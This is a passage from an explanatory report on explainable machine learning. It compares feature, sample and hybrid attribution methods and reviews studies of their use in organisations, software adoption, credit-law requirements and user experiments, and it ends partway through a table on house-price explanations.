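Deep networks don't allow such a simple division. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes several approximations. One calculates how the influence of a training text would change if each of its words changed slightly. Another trains a simple classifier to tell the most influential texts from the least influential ones, then selects the words with the largest weights.

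This method is meant to find artifacts, which are patterns in the training data that don't reflect the real task. For example, a model might learn that exclamation marks indicate toxic messages. When it classifies "yo! that's sick" as toxic, the method could highlight the "!" in an influential training message such as "shut up!". With only a list of influential messages, the developer would have to find the pattern herself.

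The researchers tested this on film reviews, where a model used ratings such as "8/10" as a shortcut. They also tested a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to say yes whenever the sentences shared most of their words, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". The table shows how often selected methods found each pattern:

| Method | Rating in a film review | Words shared by two sentences |
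|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 17% |
| Integrated Gradients on the new text | 78% | – |
| Influence alone | 0% | 32% |
| Influence, then gradients within the training text | 98% | 38% |
| Similarity, then gradients within the training text | 84% | 72% |

Influence alone did badly partly because it can't distinguish between words, so the researchers had to treat every word as equally important. Feature scores on the test sentences could not reveal the shared-word pattern because every word in those sentences was shared. The training sentences also contained words that were not shared, so highlighting could distinguish the shared words from the others.

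Choosing training texts by similarity worked much better than choosing them by influence for the shared-word pattern. A text can therefore help a developer find a pattern even if it didn't cause the error. Only the versions based on influence try to identify causes, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that these versions inherit the known problems of influence estimates. To save computation, the researchers also used only the network's last layer.

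To check a suggested pattern without relying on either kind of score, the developer changes the relevant words and runs the model again. On a dataset of tweets, the method flagged "white" as a possible contributor to predictions of toxicity. Hiding that word changed 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen word. This confirms that the model relied on the word, but not that the highlighted training tweets were the reason.

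The procedure also needs test cases that contain the pattern. If none of the examined reviews include a rating, the method is unlikely to reveal that the model relies on ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider finding suitable test cases the biggest challenge.

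## Which of these methods do organisations use?

Organisations that explain their models mostly use feature importance. Sample importance appears far less often in studies of practice, and none of these studies has a category for hybrid methods. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with small groups of people who already worked with explanations. There is also a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, and one of 118 British financial firms.

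### What had organisations deployed by 2020?

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with two groups. The first was about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The evidence on use comes from the second group, about 30 people from about 20 organisations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and about half were universities or other non-profits.

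Feature importance was by far the most common technique in the second group, and Shapley values were its most common form. The researchers tabulated eight selected use cases:

| Purpose of the model | Explanation | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Finding malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
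| Distributing cash | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Analysing sentiment | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in images | Smallest change that evades detection | Engineers |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude from all their interviews that the main audience was engineers and data scientists, who used explanations to check models before release. But the six feature importance cases in the table are split evenly between engineers and specialists such as loan officers. None of the eight cases was for the people the model assessed.

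One organisation helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a model went live, risk analysts examined its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the same features as a person would. The organisation ignored the signs of these values and presented each one as a percentage of their total. For the loan applicant whose debt added 30 points, whose late payments added 15 and whose income subtracted 3, the total is 48, so debt would account for 62.5% of the decision. Customer support staff could use these figures to answer questions, but applicants did not see the explanations.

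This organisation preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations were unexpected and did not match human intuition. That is weak evidence against LIME, since a faithful explanation of a flawed model should sometimes be surprising. In three of the six feature importance cases, the organisations judged explanations by whether the scores add up to the output. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients guarantee this, so passing the check is little evidence that they describe the model well.

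Another company used heat maps to check models that read facial expressions from videos of drivers. Its detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could review the heat maps for a single video, but they found no useful way to combine the maps from 100 million frames. None of the interviewees had deployed a global explanation.

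The data scientists who did not yet use explanations mostly hoped for help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. Some also wanted to monitor changes in the incoming data, respond to customers' complaints or pass the internal audits that financial regulation requires.

### An insurer tries influence functions

More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them. Bhatt and colleagues describe an insurer that wanted to show customers how it priced similar drivers. It used influence functions to search for the past drivers who had most affected each customer's prediction.

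The insurer struggled to give customers an answer because the calculation involves the Hessian and was too slow. When the insurer let it finish, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who were important for every customer, so the explanations pointed customers to drivers unlike any of them.

If the model fits a driver very badly, his gradient can be large enough to put him near the top of most customers' lists, as with the bank's past loss of 10.

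The insurer also seems to have chosen a method that did not suit its aim. It wanted to show customers similar drivers, which weighted retrieval would have found without needing the Hessian.

This is a single case from 2020 or earlier, and newer methods such as EK-FAC and TrackStar have made influence estimates much faster to compute. However, none of the later studies described here reports a successful deployment.

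### Interviews since 2020

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. They recruited eight through their own contacts and six through referrals. They state in the abstract that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME, but their detailed results give this only limited support, linking Shapley values to five of the 14 practitioners and LIME to one.

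One table in the study lists eight participants as having "no standard practices" for explaining models, although two of them mention Shapley values elsewhere. Others relied on plots, rules, "what if" explanations or dashboards they had built themselves. Data scientists tended to use SHAP and LIME for technical and legal audiences, but had no standard method for end users. Ten participants found it hard to communicate with non-technical people, and seven complained about a lack of standard approaches.

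*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is an interview study of people who work with models that process text. The team contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. The list of participants shows ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere the paper gives nine and six. Eight interviewees had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. Three mentioned other methods, such as attention scores or decision trees.

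Most of the interviewees wanted to justify a model's decisions to users or clients, and some wanted to debug it. Explainability was a main requirement of the work for seven, an extra feature for five and not a consideration for three. Only four thought their current methods were sufficient for their goals.

No method in this study scored training examples, but one of the academics wanted an explanation that would identify the data behind wrong decisions. Sample importance is designed to do this, so its absence from the results doesn't mean nobody wanted it.

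Explanation tools may have become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, reports that companies' use of software for explaining and auditing models has grown since 2023, and that practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features and outputs that matter most to a particular audience. However, it is difficult to establish an increase from interview studies, because each usually covers different people at a single point in time.

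### A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked people with experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only models that people can read directly. The main results cover the other 34, of whom 24 worked at universities and only six in industry. The question covered methods people had studied as well as those they had used, so the answers describe research projects more than company practices.

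Feature attribution was the most common class, chosen by 24 people (70.6%) who together named 16 different methods. Only three people (8.8%) had worked with data attribution.

The respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method:

| Reason | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
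| User-friendly interface | 23.5% |

Six of the nine people who had used only readable models (66.7%) cited rigorous research. With so few people, the contrast is suggestive at best.

The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each chosen by 58.8% of respondents. Debugging followed at 52.9%, and only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. Compliance is probably more important in companies than this figure suggests, since four of the 14 practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed described explainability as a legal or regulatory requirement.

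The respondents were more positive than the text specialists interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues. Of the respondents, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. The two results are compatible, since a method can help with a project without being enough to meet the project's goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

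The respondents' satisfaction is not good evidence that the explanations were correct. To check correctness, 44.1% compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 35.3% used a quantitative measure. Another 23.5% did not check, and more than half of this group assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. This approach would miss explanations that are plausible but wrong.

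### What do researchers publish?

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They say the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but their results table also includes ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and they agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

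| Type of explanation | Share of the 34 respondents | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% | 18% |
| Concept-based | 29.4% | 31% |
| Counterfactual | 26.5% | Not counted |
| Based on a language model | 23.5% | Not counted |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.8% | 19% |
| Data attribution | 8.8% | 2% |

The concept-based papers include work on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The shares within each column can overlap, because a respondent could choose several answers and a paper could belong to several types.

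Feature attribution therefore accounts for a much larger share of the respondents' projects than of recent papers. Neither group is necessarily behind the other, because a person can use SHAP for years without writing a paper about it, while a conference paper usually has to offer something new. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers.

The 2% figure for data attribution, about a dozen papers, is probably too low. The researchers searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the related nouns. A paper on valuing or selecting training data may use none of these words, even if its method produces sample importance scores. The count is more reliable as a measure of how rarely papers present data attribution as explanation.

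The balance also differs between research communities. In a smaller check of 2025 papers, feature attribution's share was 23% at the computer vision conference CVPR and 9% at the language processing conference ACL. Data attribution's share was zero at CVPR and about 4% at ACL.

### Finance and other industries

The largest survey covers British finance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority and received answers from 118 firms in areas such as banking, insurance and investments (Quinn, *Bank of England Survey Finds 75% of FS Firms Now Use AI*).

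The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that roughly 70 firms, or 81% of the respondents who used AI, also used an explainability method. The most popular methods were "feature importance", meaning a general ranking of features, and Shapley values. Both belong to the feature importance branch.

None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global explanation, such as a general ranking of features. Practice may have changed between 2020 and 2024, or the two groups may have counted different things as explanations.

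This survey is better evidence about organisations than the interviews, because it covers more firms and they were not chosen for their interest in explanations. But it counts firms rather than models, so a bank that explains one of its fifty models would count towards the 81% just as much as a bank that explains all fifty.

These studies contain no comparable figures for medicine. The only healthcare case that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated used counterfactuals. The organisation wanted to find errors in people's applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and to explain how to correct them.

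In manufacturing, some potential users of explanations hardly use AI at all. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews with four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, where one of the researchers also works. The engineers still relied on traditional statistics and manual checks in their daily work. They wanted to know why something had gone wrong and where to look for the error, and some wanted to run an AI system alongside existing procedures before trusting it. Four short interviews at one company are only exploratory, but they contrast usefully with studies that recruit people who already use explanations.

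### Language model products

There is little evidence on how companies explain products built on large language models, even though these products are becoming common. In the Bank of England survey, 17% of AI use cases involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

Some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that their usual explanation methods were not feasible for models of this size. The researchers also conclude that SHAP and LIME are not directly applicable, because they need too much computation and memory. That conclusion is too strong in general, since scoring whole passages instead of tokens keeps the number of model runs small.

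Dhaini and colleagues predict that practitioners will rely less on SHAP and LIME and more on methods designed for large language models. But most of the projects in their study were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs, for which SHAP and LIME are well suited.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, eight of the 34 respondents used explanations based on language models. These could include a model's written account of its reasoning, which is not an importance score. It is also unclear from the answers whether the explanations were about a language model product or some other system.

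### What could these samples miss?

Chance alone is unlikely to explain feature attribution's lead over data attribution. If the 34 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide but wouldn't overlap, running from about 54% to 83% for feature attribution and from about 3% to 23% for data attribution.

The greater problem is that the samples were not random. Dhaini and colleagues looked for people with at least two years' experience in explainable language processing, so their study can't show how many text specialists use explanations at all. Habiba and colleagues relied on personal contacts, who may share an employer, a university or a favourite tool. Interviews like these can show that someone uses a method and how it fails, as with the insurer, but not what share of organisations use it.

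Studies that recruit people interested in explainability may also miss some uses of sample importance. An engineer who ranks training examples by influence to find wrong labels might call this data cleaning and never answer a survey about explanations. The studies therefore support the claim that organisations rarely use sample importance to explain outputs, but provide less evidence about its use in preparing data.

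The use of hybrid methods is even harder to assess. Bhatt and colleagues mention that engineers checked whether the most important features and the most similar examples made sense, a combination close to a hybrid explanation. But they did not count how many organisations did this, and neither they nor the later researchers measured the use of feature, sample and hybrid methods as a whole.

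## Why has feature importance spread further than the other two?

The studies of practice asked people why they chose a particular explanation method, but not why they scored features instead of training examples. The causes have to be inferred from what each method needs, what software exists and when laws took effect. Counterfactual explanations are a useful comparison because they share many advantages of feature importance but are less common.

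### Access and cost

The branches differ in what an organisation must have before it can calculate anything:

| Method | Model calls per explanation | Gradients | Training data | Retraining | Store of cases | Works through outputs alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Many | No | Typical values at most | No | No | Yes |
| Feature: Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | One to a few hundred | Yes | No | No | No | No |
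| Sample: leave-one-out, Data Shapley, datamodels | One per retrained model | No | All of it | Many times | No | No |
| Sample: influence functions, TracIn, TRAK | Few | Yes | All of it | None or a few times | No | No |
| Hybrid: retrieval weighted by LIME or SHAP | Many | No | Optional | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid: SimplEx | Up to hundreds | Yes | Optional | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid: prototype networks | One | Only in training | Yes | A new model design | Yes, in the model | No |
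| Counterfactual search | Many | No | Typical values at most | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters when a bank buys its credit scores from another company. The bank can send in altered applications and use LIME on the scores it gets back. It can't calculate a past borrower's influence on a score, because it has neither the training data nor the gradients.

An organisation that trains its own model has everything listed in the table, so the main obstacles are storage and computing time. To explain a two-year-old decision with sample importance, a bank would need the exact training records for the version of the model that made it, and TracIn would also need that version's checkpoints. The only direct evidence that either obstacle stopped a deployment is the case of the insurer that found influence functions too slow.

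Retrieval has a similar limit in a Google product. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, feature scores work for all types of model on its platform, but the search for similar training examples works only for models built with Google's TensorFlow software that can supply an internal representation of each input. This excludes decision trees, so a bank with a tree-based credit model could get feature scores but no similar past borrowers.

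Access and computing requirements therefore convincingly explain why sample importance is rare. They explain much less about hybrids, because weighted retrieval needs only the model's outputs and a file of old cases, which most lenders have. They don't explain the position of counterfactuals.

### The software

The feature importance libraries LIME and SHAP date from 2016 and 2017. Both can work from a model's outputs alone, so a data scientist can try them in an afternoon. A sample importance library needs access to the training data, the loss and usually the model's parameters.

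Download counts show how unevenly the branches have spread. The figures below come from the pages for *shap* on a leaderboard of Python packages, *lime* on DepScope, *dice-ml* on pepy.tech and *pytorch-influence-functions* on Ecosyste.ms, and from an older Ecosyste.ms list.

| Package | Purpose | Downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature scores | 12.3 million in 30 days | May 2026 |
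| LIME | Feature scores | 112,705 in a week | May 2026 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 25,522 in 30 days | July 2026 |
| pytorch-influence-functions | Sample scores | 401 in a month | November 2025 |
| pyDVL | Sample scores, including data valuation | 441 in a month | May 2024 |
| Kronfluence | Sample scores with EK-FAC | 96 in a month | May 2024 |

Download counts don't show how many people use a package, because automated systems download it again each time they test a program, and other packages install SHAP as a component. Counts also differ between trackers. ClickHouse showed 7.5 million monthly downloads of *shap* in May 2025, and it isn't clear how much of the difference is growth. Kronfluence was only a few months old when Ecosyste.ms counted its downloads. But even if nine in ten SHAP downloads were automatic, the rest would outnumber the downloads of any sample importance package in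 the table by more than a thousand to one.

The large cloud providers built their explanation services around the same methods. Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in 2020 with SHAP as a main feature and credit scoring as its example, as ITPro's *What is Amazon's anti-AI bias tool SageMaker Clarify?* reported. According to AWS's *Model Explainability*, Clarify calculates SHAP values for tables, images and text. It also draws partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature, but it has no method for scoring training examples.

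Microsoft introduced its Responsible AI dashboard in December 2021 (Minsoo, 2022, *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*). For tabular data, the dashboard trains a tree-based model to imitate the customer's model and calculates SHAP values for the imitation. This is fast, but the scores describe the customer's model only as well as the imitation matches it. For text, Microsoft lists SHAP. For images, it lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and several other methods. All of these methods score features. The dashboard also offers counterfactuals from the DiCE package.

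Google went furthest beyond feature scores. It offers three feature methods (sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which adds up pixel scores over image regions), but also an example search that retrieves an input's nearest neighbours. In Google's illustration, a model mistakes a bird for a plane, and the most similar training images are all dark silhouettes of planes. The developer can see from this that the training data needs more silhouettes of birds. The search only retrieves similar examples, so it doesn't measure their influence or identify the features they share.

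Two of these services are now closing. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Clarify closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS recommends that customers run the SHAP library directly, since Clarify uses it. Google Cloud deprecated its service on March 16, 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives, but names no replacement for the example search.

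The cloud services probably helped SHAP spread, but they didn't start it. Shapley values were already the most common form of feature importance in the interviews that Bhatt and colleagues published in 2020, and Clarify launched at the end of that year. Download counts are similarly hard to interpret, because maintenance can make a package popular and popularity also attracts maintainers. SHAP's *Release notes* list a new version in May 2026, while the influence function package in the table had gone almost six years without one.

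### Credit scoring and reason codes

Feature importance fits the way lenders already worked. A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each feature and adds them up. Each feature has a name that a loan officer understands, unlike a pixel or a record number.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, by Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, gives a related reason for the popularity of importance weights. Because the weights refer to features rather than the model's internals, a company can replace the model and keep the same form of explanation. It can also compare two models by their weights, and the reader doesn't need to know how either works.

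In the United States, the law reinforced this practice decades before SHAP existed. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, or that they have a right to ask for them. The current rule, Regulation B, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires lenders to name the principal reasons, not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating.

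The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons from a scorecard. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Or it can compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 85 points and the applicant has 60:

| Feature | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
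|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 34 | 8 | 14 |
| Debt | 10 | 36 | 22 | 26 | 12 |
| Years in job | 30 | 26 | 29 | −4 | −1 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 85 | 30 | 25 |

Against all applicants, her main problem is debt. Against those who just passed, it is income. The commentary accepts both answers.

These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. In a scorecard, a feature adds the same number of points regardless of the order in which features are added, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the comparison group's average. The two legal methods differ in which comparison group they use as the baseline. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a more complex model can therefore use SHAP to produce the kind of numbers its compliance staff already handle.

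Regulation B permits feature scores but doesn't require them. Its commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes, but the lender must name factors. A letter that said only "you resemble a past borrower who defaulted" would presumably fail, as would a list of influential training examples. A hybrid explanation could pass because it also names features, though the features alone would be enough.

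Rules on model risk are less specific. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which was in place when SHAP appeared, asked banks to have independent staff check a model's design, monitor its performance and compare its forecasts with real outcomes. It prescribed no explanation method. Feature scores can help reviewers check a model's design by showing whether the model relies on sensible inputs, but sample importance could also help by revealing bad training data.

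This is strong evidence that existing practice and law favoured feature importance in American consumer lending. But they can't explain why engineers who work on smile detection or review moderation also use feature importance. Very few of the researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named compliance as a goal.

### European law

European law is less favourable to feature scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, a person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A right to an explanation is mentioned only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation, so lawyers have argued for years about whether the right exists.

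State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, tested how legal experts react to actual explanations. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews about an automated credit decision. The experts saw SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which show similar cases with the opposite outcome. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged them largely by whether they would help a person exercise her rights, such as contesting the decision. State and colleagues could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study is small, but it does not support the idea that European lawyers see SHAP as the obvious way to comply.

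On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough.

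The court added that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is closer to a counterfactual than to a list of importance scores. A SHAP value alone can't provide it, as the two credit models in the earlier impossibility example showed.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including many credit applicants. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A ranked list of features could supply some of these elements, but the article doesn't mention scores, training examples or any particular technique.

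These two developments also came too late to cause the original spread. SHAP and LIME had been popular for years when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and the court ruled in 2025. The court's ruling could even help counterfactuals from now on.

### Showing other people's records

Sample importance and most hybrids can expose other people's data, a problem that feature scores largely avoid. A loan applicant who receives feature scores sees her own data and perhaps some averages, but if she is shown the past borrower most like her, she may learn his income, his debts and that he defaulted. If he is a 58-year-old vet in a small town, his neighbours could recognise him from the rest of his record even with his name removed.

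A lender can reduce the risk by showing an average of several borrowers, rounding the numbers or inventing a typical case, but each of these weakens the explanation. An average borrower was never in the training data, so the lender can't say that it influenced the model, and the model may rate it differently from the real borrowers who were averaged.

Under European law, a company can't refuse to explain a decision solely because of other people's privacy. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that believes the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the rights on each side. A bank could face this procedure repeatedly if it used real cases in its explanations, and would be less likely to if it used feature scores.

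Privacy is a plausible reason why organisations don't show past cases to customers, but there is little direct evidence for this. The insurer's reported problems were speed and irrelevant outliers. Privacy also can't explain why sample importance is rare inside companies, where the main users of explanations are engineers who may already have access to the training data.

### Do counterfactuals explain decisions better?

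Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance weights explain a prediction, but the person affected usually wants to understand a decision. For example, a bank turns a model's predicted risk into a decision by applying a threshold, and may also consider the interest rate or the expected profit. A feature can therefore change the predicted risk a great deal without changing the decision.

They give a small example, which works as follows with loan features in place of their abstract ones. An applicant has large debts, late payments and a short job history, each recorded as 1. The system calculates

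score = debt + late + 10 × debt × job + 10 × late × job

and refuses anyone with a score of 1 or more. Her score is 22. The Shapley values are 6 for debt, 6 for late payments and 10 for job history, so job history looks like the main reason. But without it her score would still be 2, and the bank would still refuse her. Job history raises the score only for people who already have one of the other problems, and the bank refuses those people anyway.

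One could calculate Shapley values for the decision instead, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Job history then correctly scores 0, and the other two features score 0.5 each. Even so, the weights don't tell the applicant what to do:

| The bank refuses applicants with | Score for debt | Score for late payments | Change that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both must go |
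| Both problems together | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either one is enough |

The two banks have different rules but identical scores. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also show that a feature can have a low importance weight and still affect the decision. This can happen when it raises the score alongside some features and lowers it alongside others, so the effects cancel out in the average.

Their alternative is a set of features that changes the decision when all of its values are replaced, for example with averages, but not when only some of them are. The first bank's refusal has one such explanation, debt and late payments together. The second bank's has two, debt alone and late payments alone.

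To find these sets in a larger model, their procedure first tries the features that lower the score most, adds others until the decision changes, and then looks for a smaller set that also changes it. Users can assign a penalty to changing each feature. If a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, it's no use telling him that a woman would not have received the warning. An infinite penalty on changing sex directs the search towards his daily habits.

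The argument is convincing for yes-or-no decisions. It's less relevant to a data scientist debugging predicted probabilities, or to a lender who uses the probability itself to set an interest rate. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that importance methods were not designed to explain decisions, and they list several advantages of SHAP for explaining predictions.

Counterfactuals also require someone to choose between several correct answers. In the paper's example, a refused loan has three: the loan was larger than average, the applicant's income was below average, or two of her credit score features were below average. SHAP produces a single list. That list also depends on choices, most importantly the baseline, but the software can make them by default without the reader seeing them.

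An American lender has a further reason to hesitate over counterfactuals, because Regulation B doesn't allow it to leave out a principal reason, and a single counterfactual may include income but omit debt. The lender could list several counterfactuals, but a ranking already resembles the notice it has to send. A counterfactual can also sound like a promise. Microsoft gives the example of Taylor, who would have got a loan with $10,000 more income and two fewer credit cards. If Taylor returns a year later after making exactly those changes, the bank may still refuse the loan because it has a new model or a stricter threshold.

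These are plausible reasons, but nobody has shown that they, and not simple unfamiliarity, keep counterfactuals from displacing importance scores.

### How much is habit and convenience?

A rival explanation is that people use SHAP because it is easy to install and popular. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports this, since ease of use and popularity were the two most common reasons for choosing a method. The continued use of LIME also supports it. People still download LIME more than 100,000 times a week, although its latest version dates from June 2020 and researchers have since criticised its instability and arbitrary settings.

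Microsoft's list of image methods also still includes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, with no mention of the debate over their failure in the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues.

SHAP and LIME had software that worked with almost any model, which helps explain why feature importance spread further. An early start doesn't explain it. Koh and Liang published their influence function paper in 2017, the same year as SHAP, and case-based reasoning is decades older. Martens and Provost proposed counterfactual explanations for document classification in 2014, before LIME and SHAP.

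Sample importance is inconvenient because it requires training data and either gradients or retraining, and better packaging would not remove those requirements. Habit is therefore at most a secondary cause of its rarity. Counterfactual search needs little more than SHAP does, names the same columns and can avoid other people's records, yet SHAP's monthly downloads are several hundred times those of DiCE, a counterfactual library. Habit, convenience and the older practice of reason codes probably account for much of that difference. They may also have limited the use of weighted retrieval, but no one has counted how many organisations have tried it.

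## Do these explanations help people judge a model's output?

Suppose a loan officer sees a model's prediction that an applicant will default, along with an explanation. The explanation might please her, teach her how the model will rate the next applicant, help her notice that the model has made a mistake, or help her make better decisions about who gets a loan. An explanation can achieve some of these outcomes and fail at others, though studies often treat all four as one.

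Researchers propose far more explanation methods than they test on people. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) cite a review of 512 articles on explainability, almost 60% of which included no evaluation, and another of more than 300 papers, only a fifth of which included tests with users.

### Which explanations do people like?

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians and showed them three explanations of a simple made-up prediction: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual and a set of weighted rules. The clinicians clearly tended to prefer the feature scores, which they could understand at a glance. Counterfactuals took longer to understand, and one clinician objected that a counterfactual meant looking at a different patient. The rules gave a sense of control, but two clinicians thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

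The simplicity of the feature scores also made some clinicians suspicious. One found it almost "not believable" that a complex medical decision could depend on a few bars. Two others said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased towards it.

The interviews didn't cover explanations that show similar past patients, but Röber and colleagues describe earlier interviews that Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) held with ten clinicians. Those clinicians valued feature scores and found examples less helpful, because the choice of example depends on how one defines similarity, and patients who seem alike can have very different outcomes.

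In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained a model to find reports of structural shortcuts in software that cause extra work later. Software experts found the feature scores from both SHAP and LIME useful, and generally preferred LIME because it was clearer and easier to use.

These preferences matter because people will probably ignore explanations they dislike. But the clinicians didn't have to show that they understood the model, and the experts judged how clear LIME was. The next two experiments measured both opinion and understanding, and the results differed.

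### Can people predict what the model will do?

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested whether explanations help people anticipate a detector, a model that decides whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one type of explanation and went through four phases:

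1. Study the detector's decisions on a first set of texts, without explanations.
2. Predict its decisions on a second set.
3. Look at the first set again, now with explanations.
4. Predict its decisions on the second set again.

The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which gives if-then rules such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually answer 'machine'". They also asked participants how strongly they agreed that the explanations would help them in the second round of predictions, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement.

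| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | "Will help me" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

LIME received the best rating, but participants scored 13.12% lower with it than they had at the start, a drop of about 10 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant change. The small gains for SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance.

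These results are not enough to conclude that LIME harms understanding in general. No group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so tiredness or practice may have affected the scores. The significance test also treats every answer as independent, although each participant gave many. Finally, LIME highlighted only ten words, while SHAP scored every word in the text. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why people liked LIME but did badly with it.

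Another possible cause is that the highlighted words weren't the ones the detector relied on. In one of the paper's automatic tests of faithfulness, LIME did no better than random scores. SHAP did best on most of these tests, yet its users didn't improve significantly either. Even a faithful list of words describes only one text, so it may not help much in predicting the detector's decision on the next one.

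#### House prices

The user study of LEAFAGE, which shows similar houses beside a chart of feature scores, found a similar gap between opinion and understanding. In *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, Adhikari (2018) asked people recruited online to imagine buying a house. An application predicted whether each house had a high or low value. After seeing a prediction, participants rated the explanation and then guessed what the application would predict for another house nearby in the data.

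Adhikari analysed the answers of 86 people, each of whom saw ten predictions with every type of explanation. That gives 860 answers per type:

| Explanation | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Transparency rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
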